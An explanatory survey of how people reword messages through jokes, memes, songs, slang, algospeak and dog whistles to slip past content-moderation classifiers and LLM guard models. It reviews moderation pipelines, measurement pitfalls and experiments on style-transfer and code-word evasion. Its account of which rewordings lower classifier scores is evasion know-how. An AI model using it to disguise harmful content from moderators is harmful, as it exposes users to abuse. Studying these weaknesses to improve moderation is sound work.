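# Genre and style shifting as a way of evading content moderation classifiers

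## What style shifting is and how automated moderation works

Genre and style shifting means changing the form of a message, while keeping its point, so that automated content moderation no longer flags it. For example, someone might take a statement that a platform would remove in plain words and turn it into a joke, a cartoon, a song or a line of slang that its intended readers still understand but the screening software may not detect. Scammers, harassers and propagandists can use this, but so can people who break no rules. The Conversation's *What is algospeak* gives the example of sexual assault victims who want to talk about what happened to them, and whose posts an algorithm may take down as violations.

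Platforms rely on software for moderation because users post more than any staff could read. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a single quarter. Moderation classifiers do most of the screening. These are models that score content for breaking a rule and trigger removal, demotion (showing the post to fewer people) or review when the score exceeds a set threshold. A guard model is a moderation classifier that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model such as a chatbot. Researchers test guard models in much the same way as other moderation classifiers.

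### Form and meaning

A genre or style shift changes the form of a message but still lets the intended audience work out its meaning. Outsiders may well miss the meaning, and sometimes the writer intends them to.

Researchers who build programs for rewriting text have had to draw the same line between form and meaning. *Text Style Transfer* (2020) defines content as the subject matter or argument an author wants to deliver, and style as, in practice, whatever attribute the example texts differ in, such as formality. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an overview, extends style to how a text organises its paragraphs and develops its theme, which comes close to genre. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) points out that the field has no stable definition of style, and that some supposed changes of style, such as turning a hostile review into a friendly one, necessarily change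 the meaning. Jokes often raise this problem, because a threat rewritten as a joke may be a disguised threat or may no longer be a threat at all.

Style shifting differs from several other ways of altering a post. Typing noise and hidden characters change the symbols in a word, but a human still reads the same word. The classic example is leetspeak, in which early bulletin-board users replaced letters with digits. A spelling-correction program can undo much of it without interpreting the message. Translation moves a message into another language, perhaps in exactly the same tone, so a failure there may only show that the classifier handles that language poorly. Other edits change what the post claims. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates this with a false health headline. A screenshot of the headline with a computer's menu bar across the top still makes the same false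 claim, so a filter should remove it. The filter should leave up another copy that looks nearly identical but has two changed words that make the headline true.

A harmless example illustrates the four main forms of style shifting. Suppose a café's online forum forbids complaints about the soup. A customer could post a mock award for the soup's long service (humour), draw a spoon climbing out of the bowl (cartoons and memes), or sing the complaint to a nursery tune (music). Regulars might use a nickname for the soup that the forum's owner has never heard (slang and coded words). This last form is old, and The Conversation gives the example of Cockney rhyming slang, in which "dog and bone" meant the telephone.

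Algospeak is wording that people alter or invent so that readers will understand it but automated moderation will miss it. Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Among the New Words*, treat it as more than a stock of slang words because people use it to get around someone else's control. They also distinguish swapping letters for symbols, which is closer to typing noise, from replacing whole words, which is a true change of style. Some replacements have since passed into everyday speech, so a person who uses one today may not be evading anything. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed TikTok creators for *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* and extended the term to images, sounds and gestures. The narrower sense, which covers only wording, is more useful for comparing evidence because different software checks text and images.

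### From upload to appeal

Platforms organize their moderation differently and publish only some of the details. The sequence below relies on Meta's descriptions of its system, which it has published at some length.

Before a model classifies a new post, the platform can check whether it has already judged the same item. It computes a hash, a numerical fingerprint of the file, and looks for it in a database. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a shared hash database for its member companies. A cryptographic hash finds exact copies, while a perceptual hash finds images and videos that look alike or have a similar structure. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that a perceptual hash is computed from a reduced version of the picture, so that small edits yield the same fingerprint. Two different pictures can also produce the same hash, which is partly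 why the paper recommends that people check the matches. Matching works well against a meme that thousands of accounts repost, but it misses a new drawing or a newly recorded song with an old message, because the hash captures how the file looks or sounds, not what it means.

Content that matching does not settle goes to classifiers for text, images and sound. Traditionally, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns features that distinguish the two. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is not trained on the policy itself. It infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. If those examples were mostly blunt, an indirect version of the same message is a new kind of input. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it meets in use.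 Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, report that older classifiers may catch a specific insult but miss sarcasm or dog whistles, remarks whose hostile meaning only some listeners recognise.

Humour and slang are mainly a problem for the text classifier, but the message of a cartoon or song may not be in any text. Software can extract a cartoon's caption, but the meaning often depends on the caption and drawing together. Similarly, a transcript of a song omits the delivery. Kath and colleagues cite an experiment by Irfan (2025) on short conversations, in which a model that used both transcript and tone of voice reached 92% accuracy, compared with 86% and 88% for two text-only models. Irfan did not report separately on the conversations where tone decided the meaning, so the gain only roughly indicates how much a transcript leaves out.

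A more recent step hands the written rule to a large language model along with the post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets this out formally. An instruction $I$, a policy $P$ and a piece of content $C$ are joined into one prompt $q$, and the model estimates

$$P_\theta(y = 1 \mid q),$$

the probability that the content violates the policy, where $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters. The paper's sample prompt also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. That is a real advantage against jokes and coded words, which are often obscure alone and obvious in company.

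Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company's newer systems can understand slang, emoji meanings and code words that change quickly or vary by region. Its example, a fake shop that the system spotted from a real logo, low prices and a suspicious web address, has little to do with slang. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), even minor changes in how a policy is worded or presented can alter a language model's decision on the same content. The verdict on a post may therefore change over time for reasons unrelated to its style.

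Language models are too slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its reasoning model should assess, and Kath and colleagues describe a similar division of labour on large platforms. This means that a model that could recognise the sarcasm in a restyled post assesses it only if the simpler classifier flags it first. OpenAI reduces this problem by setting its first stage to miss very little in areas such as biology and self-harm. It also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy.

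Behavioural detection finds abusive accounts by how they act, connect and register, whatever they post. Platforms use it against what Meta calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which networks of accounts work together to mislead people using false identities. Turning a slogan into a song does not hide the fact that fifty accounts registered on the same afternoon, so all four forms matter least at this step. Meta's takedown reports describe networks largely by their structure. One Iranian network, for example, had invented political scientists and a second tier of accounts to amplify them. But a lone user who posts an offensive cartoon may leave no such pattern.

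According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), human reviewers step in where the technology "misses something or needs more input". They can recognise a parody or a local nickname if they know the culture. But Meta ranks their queue by severity, how fast people are sharing the post, and how likely the post is to break the rules. A successful disguise makes a post seem less likely to break the rules, so the post that most needs a human reader can end up low in the queue.

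The human share of this work is also shrinking. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests that year, as relayed by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta was aiming for more than 90% in some formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Five months later Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also includes Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because average performance across all violations can improve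 while moderation of jokes and dialect gets worse.

The last stage is the appeal, where users can contest a removal. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Authors have no reason to appeal when a post stays up, so their appeals reveal wrongly removed jokes far more readily than jokes that should have been removed but weren't, which someone else has to report.

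### What a threshold costs

In this invented example, a platform receives 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules. Its filter catches 90 of the 100 when they are written plainly, and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 permitted posts. The rule-breakers then restyle their posts, and the filter catches only 60. The platform lowers the filter's threshold until it catches 90 again, but many more ordinary jokes and songs now score above it, so the number of wrongly flagged posts rises to 45.

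| Situation (invented) | Caught, of 100 | False positives, of 900 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain posts, original threshold | 90 | 9 | 90% | 91% |
| Restyled posts, original threshold | 60 | 9 | 60% | 87% |
| Restyled posts, lower threshold | 90 | 45 | 90% | 67% |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that a classifier catches. A false positive is a permitted item that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules. It was 90 out of 99 at first and 90 out of 135 at the end. The platform again catches 90 rule-breaking items, but one flag in three is now a mistake.

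One in ten is a high estimate of the share of posts that break the rules. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts did, the same error rates would give a precision of about 48% at the original threshold and 15% at the lower one. When violations are rarer, lowering the threshold wrongly flags more innocent people's posts for each additional restyled post it catches.

The label flip rate is how often a classifier's verdict changes when wording changes but meaning does not. Studies of rewording need careful reading because they can calculate this rate in different ways. In the example, suppose that the 60 restyled posts still caught were all among the original 90. Then 30 verdicts have flipped, which a study could report as 33% of the posts caught at first, 30% of all the rule-breaking posts, or 3% of everything on the platform.

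Published precision figures can also hide missed posts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures cover decisions by reviewers as well as software. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision from samples of content it has already acted on, which cannot include missed posts. In the invented case, restyling lowered the filter's recall by 30 points but its precision by only 4, and an outsider might attribute the drop in precision to noise.

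These measures can differ widely, as an older example shows. Facebook (2021) announced that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when it began counting. It acknowledged that this rate does not measure what it misses. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* recounts that internal documents leaked at about that time included an estimate by company researchers that Facebook acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech. Facebook disputed the way critics used the leak. The two percentages can both be true because the first is a share of removals and the second is a share of all hate speech.

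Facebook's preferred measure was prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, estimated from a sample of what people see. Prevalence includes posts the filter missed. If every post in the invented example drew equal views and the filter acted before anyone saw them, restyling would raise prevalence from 1.1% to 4.3%. But language models increasingly label the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that checks such labels against the majority vote of three people before relying on them. This is a sensible precaution, but if similar models do both the enforcing and the measuring, a style that leads one to misclassify a post could do the same to the other, and the estimate would then leave out the missed posts.

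### Four reasons why a post stays up

In the café example, the cartoon of the escaping spoon is still on the forum a week later. Its cartoon form may have got it past the classifier, which would mean that the classifier examined the drawing and scored it below the threshold. Showing this would require that score and the same classifier's score for the same complaint in plain words.

Alternatively, the policy may allow the cartoon, either because the forum's rule has an exception for satire or because the drawing is so mild that it no longer amounts to a complaint. In that case, the filter was right to leave it up.

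Perhaps the classifier worked and sent the drawing to the owner, who found it funny, misread it, or decided it was not worth a quarrel, and left it up. In that case, the change of form may have influenced a person's judgment rather than exposed a weakness in the software.

The drawing may also have stayed up because nobody checked it. The forum may have no image classifier, or the owner may never have got to the drawing in the review queue. A plain written complaint in the same queue might have stayed up just as long, in which case the style made no difference.

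A post that stays up looks the same from outside whichever of the four reasons applies. Facebook (2019) gave a similar list of four reasons why people see harmful content: late detection, slow review, a mistaken decision, and no detection or report at all. It said that prevalence measures all of them together, so that figure can't separate a fooled classifier from a slow review queue. Facebook's list omits content that the policy allows, because prevalence counts only violations. A journalist who finds a hundred coded posts still online has even less information than the company, with no classifier scores or review records. An experimenter with direct access to a classifier can isolate the first reason, a missed score, but can't tell from that whether a platform's reviewers would have caught the post later. Interpreting any experiment, takedown report or appeal ruling therefore requires establishing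 which of the four reasons applied, and whether the same message in plain form would have had a different outcome.

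## Why a change of form can lower a classifier's score, and what it costs the message

Some notation makes the comparison between a plain message and its restyled version exact. Write a message as

$$x = g(c, s),$$

where $c$ is its content, $s$ is its style, and $g$ is whatever process turns the two into a finished post. In the café example, $c$ is the complaint about the soup, and $s$ might be plain prose, a mock award or a nursery tune. The classifier computes a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1 and flags the post if the score reaches a threshold $t$. Evasion by style occurs when $c$ breaks the rule and

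$$f(g(c, s)) \ge t \quad \text{but} \quad f(g(c, s')) < t.$$

In words, the classifier flags the content in style $s$ and passes the same content in style $s'$.

Suppose the café's threshold is 0.80. A plain complaint scores 0.95 and the mock award scores 0.60, so the award evades the filter. If the award had scored 0.82, the style would have lowered the score, but the filter would still have caught the message. If the plain complaint had scored only 0.81, almost any rewording might have brought it below the threshold. The evasion rate in an experiment therefore depends partly on how close to the threshold its plain messages started.

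The definition also requires $c$ to stay fixed, so a mock award too gentle to count as a complaint is not evasion. Neither is a message that nobody can decode, because it passes the filter without conveying anything to its readers.

The notation resembles that of von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, a study of how image models learn. They treat a cropped or recoloured copy of a picture as the same content in a new style, and prove that, under certain conditions, training on such pairs lets a model separate content from style. The proof allows content to influence style, which suits moderation, since people often make threats in a threatening tone. It also assumes that $g$ is invertible, meaning that each $x$ can come from only one combination of content and style, which is a reasonable simplification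 for a photograph of an object but much less so for a joke.

### Unfamiliar wording and misleading cues

The simplest reason for a lower score is distribution shift: the classifier's training data contained few messages like the restyled one. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested this with 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaced one word with a recent coinage that meant the same thing, so the correct verdict did not change. Their label flip rate is the share of all pairs on which a model's two verdicts differed:

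$$\text{label flip} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i) \ne \hat{y}(x_i')\right].$$

Six of the 20 models, all from before 2025, changed their label on more than 10% of pairs. This rate counts changes in both directions, so it includes harmless sentences that a model newly flagged as well as hateful ones it newly missed. A model can also get a perfect score of zero by giving every sentence the same label, as three of the 20 did.

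More recent training data does not necessarily solve the problem. GPT-4o scored 0.76 at identifying hateful content in Reddit posts from 2017, on a measure that combines precision and recall. On posts from 2022 it scored 0.60, although its training data ran to October 2023. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older meanings of words because their training data contains more examples of them. For example, "gammon" meant ham long before it became a political insult. The posts may also have become harder to judge, so vocabulary may not explain the whole decline. Still, *HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found that hate-speech classifiers scored much lower on posts written long before or after their training data.

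Newer language models are better than conventional classifiers at detecting unfamiliar coded language. For *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, about 45% of which contained coded language. Conventional classifiers were 68% accurate at telling whether a post was coded when the test keywords were absent from their training data. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 reached 83% to 84% when the prompt described how people encode meaning. But the task was only to detect coded language, which a model can do without knowing whether the post breaks a rule.

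A classifier can also fail because it learned the wrong lesson from familiar data. If most of the banned posts in its training set were blunt, bluntness itself becomes evidence of a violation, and a polite version of the same message loses that evidence. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper from another field, gives a compact definition of such a cue. It divides the input into a core feature and a spurious feature, and writes $y$ for the correct answer. The spurious feature satisfies

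$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in use}.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". During training, the spurious feature helps predict the answer even when the core feature is known, but when the classifier is in use, it adds no information beyond the core feature.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains how training can lead a standard classifier to rely on a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the label but doesn't define it. The classifier can use this cue to fit most of the training examples correctly and confidently. The remaining error on those examples is then too small to do much to make the classifier learn the core feature. It memorises the exceptions, performs well on similar data, and may fail badly when the data changes even slightly.

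The cues a classifier relies on need not relate to harm. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) reports that Wiegand and colleagues found "football" and "commentator" among the words most strongly associated with the hateful label in one dataset, because its creators had sampled posts too narrowly. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) cite a 2021 test of four hate-speech models. The models classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, but were right only about 18% to 40% of the time when people harmlessly used a slur about their own group. Friendly swearing is common in training data and friendly uses of slurs are rare, so the models had apparently learned to discount swear words but not slurs.

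The same reliance on particular words makes classifiers miss hateful messages that don't contain them. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 for *Lost in Moderation*. Google's Perspective missed 21% of the hateful items in a collection of long, explicit comments, but 75% in a collection of mostly indirect ones. The two collections also differ in length and origin, so style explains only part of the gap. Perspective is now being phased out, and platforms are turning to language models instead, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026).

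Sabadin and colleagues found that the problem persists in newer systems. They tested five open systems in 11 languages on telling indirect hate from harmless posts that resembled it. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than individual native speakers. Two of the three authors work for a company with an interest in the result, though the test data are public. Developers of guard models are trying to fix this. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training on pairs of prompts that share a topic and wording but differ in intent, while *GLiGuard* (2026) still lists sensitivity to harmless trigger words as future work.

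### Meaning outside the text

More and better examples can reduce both of these problems. They cannot help when the wording does not determine the meaning. In the notation above, two different contents may produce exactly the same text:

$$g(c_1, s_1) = g(c_2, s_2) = x, \qquad c_1 \ne c_2.$$

Sabadin and colleagues construct an example in which someone asks a 13-year-old not to tell a parent about their chats. This is a warning sign if it comes from an unknown adult, but innocent if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. Because the wording is identical, a classifier that receives only the text $x$ must give both messages the same score.

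Suppose 100 such messages arrive and 30 are harmful. Flagging them all produces 70 false positives, and passing them all misses the 30 harmful ones. Retraining the filter on the wording can only trade one kind of error for the other. The filter needs a second input, such as who sent the message, to whom, and what they said before.

Irony, allusion and in-jokes depend on information that isn't in the text. A reader recognises an ironic compliment by knowing what the writer really thinks, and an in-joke by knowing the event behind it. Platforms can supply some of this information by adding account details to a language model's prompt, but those details won't explain a joke that began in an offline conversation.

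Once people use a code word widely, or explain it online, a model can learn it like any other word. Classifiers therefore have the most lasting difficulty with words that people still use in both harmful and harmless ways, such as reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and no system reliably agreed with them. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

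In that comparison, the annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a post's wording may not reveal. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect missing information about the author rather than poor judgment. If so, a longer definition was unlikely to fix it.

### Being understood and being missed

A writer who relies on what readers already know will lose the readers who don't know it. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) model the trade-off between being understood and avoiding detection. They build on Herbert Clark's description of conversation as a joint activity that depends on common ground, the knowledge that participants share. In algospeak, the moderation system is a bystander that the writer wants to exclude.

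Let $d$ be the amount of alteration, and let $\kappa$ stand for the readers' shared background. The fraction of readers who understand the message follows a falling logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S:

$$U_\kappa(d) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha_\kappa (d - \beta_\kappa)}}.$$

Here $\alpha_\kappa$ sets how steeply understanding falls, and $\beta_\kappa$ is the midpoint, where half the readers have lost the meaning. More shared background moves $\beta_\kappa$ to the right, so the group tolerates more alteration. The probability of detection, $D(d)$, also falls along a logistic curve, with its own slope and midpoint. A writer who wants both reach and safety would choose the $d$ that maximises

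$$U_\kappa(d)\,\bigl(1 - D(d)\bigr),$$

the fraction of readers who understand multiplied by the chance that the detector misses the message. Little alteration keeps the first factor high and the second low, and heavy alteration does the reverse. Whether there is a useful middle depends on which curve falls first.

Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, using only sentences that GPT-4o correctly identified as misinformation. GPT-4o then picked the six words in each sentence that had most influenced its classification. A researcher altered these words one at a time, starting with the most influential, to produce five levels of alteration. The researcher did this for each of seven strategies, including respelling, abbreviation, paraphrase and code words, which gave 700 altered sentences (20 × 5 × 7).

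Seven language models then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation. The same models also stood in for readers by trying to reconstruct the original words, and a reconstruction counted as correct if it was more than 95% similar to the original.

Consider code words on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The fitted detection curve has a steepness of 1.48 and a midpoint of 2.71 words, so the fraction of sentences that the model misses is

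$$1 - D(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.48(d - 2.71)}}.$$

With three words replaced, the exponent is $-1.48 \times 0.29 \approx -0.43$. Since $e^{-0.43} \approx 0.65$, the missed fraction is $1/1.65$, or 61%. The fitted curve for reconstruction is much steeper, at 5.53, with a midpoint of only 0.85 words.

| Words replaced by code words | Sentences missed (fitted) | Sentences reconstructed (fitted) |
|---|---|---|
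| 0 | 2% | 99% |
| 1 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 26% | under 1% |
| 3 | 61% | under 1% |
| 4 | 87% | under 1% |

With one unfamiliar code word, 40% of reconstructions were reportedly correct, slightly more than the fitted curve predicts. Most of the meaning was still lost, and the detector caught about 93% of the sentences. The model multiplies the fraction of correct reconstructions by the fraction of sentences that escape detection, which gives a value of about 3% for one code word, compared with 2% for an unaltered sentence. With two code words, the value is close to zero. On these figures, a writer addressing strangers gains almost nothing from an unfamiliar code.

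Spelling changes had the opposite problem, because the model could still reconstruct most of the respelled words at every level but also flagged more than 80% of the sentences after five alterations. Language models have also learned the conventions that let a reader undo a respelling. Abbreviations fell between these extremes. The midpoints for detection and understanding were both a little above four words, so the two failed at roughly the same point.

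The pattern was broadly similar in the other models. As alteration increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and reconstruction fell significantly in 33. With code words, all seven models failed to reconstruct half the sentences once about 0.5 to 1.2 words were altered, but they did not fail to detect half the sentences until at least 1.7 words were altered.

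### How far to trust the curves

The stand-in readers had a harder job than the detector because they had to recover the altered words almost exactly. A detector needs only the gist of a sentence, which a few surviving words about masks and oxygen may supply. Requiring exact recovery penalizes paraphrase most, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning while changing the words. Its reconstruction midpoint on GPT-4o-mini was only 0.76 words, which is absurdly low as an estimate of when people stop understanding paraphrases. The gap between the curves for code words may therefore exaggerate how quickly human readers lose the meaning.

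Some of the misses may also not have been mistakes. Under the formal model, an altered text counts as understood only if it keeps its original meaning, but no human readers checked whether the test sentences did. A sentence with its four most telling words replaced may no longer make a recognisable false claim, so a model that finds no misinformation in it could be right. The message would then have failed, which is not evasion as defined at the start of this section.

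With only 20 sentences, the estimates are rough. A rate of 40% is eight sentences, and sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The paper also gives two midpoints for GPT-4o-mini's detection of code words, 2.71 in one table and 3.70 in another. At four words, the lower midpoint predicts a miss rate of 87% and the higher one predicts 61%. The reported rate was 80%, closer to the lower midpoint's prediction. Two unrelated models also have identical reconstruction midpoints, to four decimal places, for five of the seven strategies, which suggests an error in the fitting or the reporting. The downward trends are more believable than any particular midpoint.

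None of the seven models is current at the end of 2026. The test provides little evidence that a stronger model would decode more and so catch more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, among the most recent of the seven, missed half the sentences after about 1.7 code words, fewer than it took for GPT-4o-mini. Perhaps they were less likely to label an unintelligible sentence as misinformation.

The largest uncertainty is the readers' background. The test used unfamiliar substitutions, and the model predicts that a group which already knows a code can read far more of it. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives some human evidence for this, from a test in which people explained 100 expressions popular with children. The 24 users aged 11 to 14 gave the right basic meaning 98% of the time, compared with 68% for parents and 72% for professional moderators.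 Young users had validated the reference meanings, which probably raised their score, and there were only 12 moderators. But the 26-point gap between the children and the moderators is hard to explain by these limitations alone.

For such a group, understanding might stay near 100% however many code words a message contains. The trade-off would then largely disappear, and only the detection curve would matter. At three code words, the product would be about 61% instead of nearly zero, at least until the detector also learned the code.

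Fillies and colleagues assume that the writer wants to reach as many people as possible. They infer that moderators benefit when writers move from loose paraphrase to more formal codes, because outsiders must learn the code before the message can influence them. That makes sense for a propagandist trying to persuade strangers, but it is less reassuring when a harasser is writing to friends who already know the joke, or a dealer to regular customers.

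## Experiments on written text: slang, coded words, humour and borrowed styles

An experiment on wording needs a classifier's scores for the plain and restyled versions of a message, and people to confirm that the restyled version still breaks the rule. Early experiments usually compared the scores thoroughly, but they checked the meaning only on a small sample, on different material, or by the researchers' own judgement.

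### The first attacks on hate-speech classifiers

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven published hate-speech classifiers trained on tweets or Wikipedia comments and attacked them with misspellings, altered spacing and added words. The strongest attack changed the word boundaries and appended one friendly word. The five classifiers that processed text word by word fell to 0.00 or 0.01 on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The two that processed it character by character fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. The researchers based their claim that people could still follow the altered text on earlier research into reading and their own judgement.

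Most of these changes are typing noise rather than changes of style. The paper's result on unaltered text is more relevant to style. A classifier that scored 0.86 on Wikipedia comments like those in its training data scored between 0.24 and 0.50 on three collections of tweets. A change of source could therefore lower a classifier's score as much as a deliberate attack, although the collections also defined hate differently, which explains some of the drop.

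Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, came closer to slang by replacing whole words. They gathered 13 million deleted tweets and discarded those that existing classifiers flagged. They used the remaining 8.5 million to train a program to find words that people use in similar contexts to offensive ones. The program then replaced the words that most raised a tweet's score on one classifier, and the researchers tested the altered tweet on a different classifier. This is realistic because someone posting on a platform usually can't see the platform's own scores.

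On the larger of two test collections, Perspective caught 97% of offensive tweets in their original wording, and the replacements lowered that by 43 points on average. Across all five systems tested, the drops on this collection ranged from 33 to 69 points. On the smaller collection, where the systems had caught only 54% to 69% of the original tweets, the drops ranged from 11 to 46 points.

Three crowdworkers compared 50 of the rewritten tweets with the originals. By majority vote, 31 kept the same meaning, 17 kept part of it and two lost it. If the 43 newly missed tweets in every 100 resembled that sample, about 27 would have kept their full meaning. The true number may be lower, because a classifier should pass a rewrite that has lost its offensive content. Some replacements were misspellings, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new vocabulary.

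### Scripture, Shakespeare and song lyrics

A borrowed literary style is a purer test because it changes the register of a whole sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used a program that rewrites sentences in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. They tested it on BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, three small language models trained to classify text. For each sentence, the program produced up to 50 new versions, stopping when one changed the classifier's label.

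In hate-speech detection, the style attack succeeded on 51% of sentences against BERT, 59% against ALBERT and 31% against DistilBERT. An older program that changed only sentence structure succeeded on 1% to 8%, so register seems to matter beyond grammar. Both programs did much better against classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, where the style attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Qi and colleagues suspect that hate-speech classifiers depend heavily on particular abusive words, which are hard to remove by paraphrasing.

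The allowance of 50 attempts makes these rates look more impressive than they are. If every rewrite of every sentence had the same independent chance $p$ of success, then the result for BERT would require

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50} = 0.51,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.014$. In other words, a single rewrite might work as rarely as one time in 70. The real average could be higher, since some sentences were probably easy to disguise and others nearly impossible, but the published figure can't distinguish these cases. A person who posts one poetic version of an insult does not have a 51% chance of getting it past BERT merely because a program with 50 attempts did.

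Human readers checked the rewrites only for the sentiment task. Of 200 successful attacks, 49.5% kept the original sentiment. The rest did not, so the classifier's new verdict on them may have been right. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), which concerns hidden triggers planted in training data, also suggests that automatic style transfer may change the correct label of some sentences. If the hate-speech rewrites kept their meaning no more often, the attack success rate against BERT would fall from 51% to about 25%.

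### Test sets with agreed answers

The other approach is to write short statements whose correct label is clear and see which kinds a classifier gets wrong. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 such statements, covering 18 kinds of hateful expression and 11 kinds of harmless statement that resemble hate. Five trained annotators labelled each statement, and the researchers dropped any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

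Phrasing hatred as a question did not help it get past Perspective, which caught 99% of such statements and 99% of those that expressed hatred outright. Perspective caught only 85% of implied insults, and two versions of BERT caught 71% and 61% of them, compared with 89% and 91% of outright hatred. Hinting therefore seems to help a message get through, but the implied insults were different sentences, not rewrites of the explicit ones. Each kind of statement was also tested with only about 20 sentences, repeated for seven target groups, so three awkward sentences could account for all the implied insults Perspective missed.

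The set contains little slang that would carry over into other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten more languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs and innocent words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) includes hateful statements containing emoji and matching versions that use words instead, which HateCheck lacked. Three annotators labelled each of the 3,930 statements in the set, and the researchers replaced 119 that were ambiguous or unrealistic. This is the best controlled of the early experiments because, for most of the set, people had confirmed that both versions were hateful.

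Perspective was 66% accurate on the original emoji statements and 82% accurate on the versions without emoji. It caught 92% of the statements in which an emoji replaced an insulting description, but only 14% of those in which an emoji replaced the name of the target group. It caught 98% of both kinds when they were written in words. Perspective apparently relied so heavily on the group's name that it could barely detect hatred without it. This would also explain why it still flagged 80% of the statements that became harmless when a friendly emoji replaced a threatening one, since the group's name stayed in words.

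This weakness was fairly easy to repair. Kirk and colleagues asked annotators to write emoji posts that would fool a different classifier, then retrained that classifier on about 2,000 of them. Its score on such posts rose from 0.49 to 0.77, while its score on posts without emoji stayed almost the same. Two more rounds added almost nothing. The classifier had evidently needed examples of emoji in hateful posts more than a new design.

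### Dog whistles

Most emoji are easy to interpret, but a dog whistle is harder to test because it also has an ordinary meaning. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck and filled the gap for the target group with its plain name, a slur or a dog whistle. The resulting 7,665 sentences were aimed mostly at Black, Jewish or transgender people. Perspective scored the dog-whistle versions lower for toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack than those with plain names or slurs.

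The comparison holds the rest of the sentence fixed, but it doesn't show that the coded meaning caused the drop. Sentences with slurs, especially antisemitic ones, also scored lower on average than those with plain group names, even though a slur doesn't make a hateful sentence milder. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have recognised some slurs as names for groups. This fits the emoji results, where removing the group's name accounted for nearly all of the effect.

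Some antisemitic dog whistles, such as "bankers", are also common finance terms, so a template that insults bankers may be an attack on Jews or on a profession. HateCheck labels abuse of professions as non-hateful, so a low score for such a sentence is not clearly a mistake. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) presents a large collection of dog whistles in context, built to help language models tell coded from plain uses of the same word.

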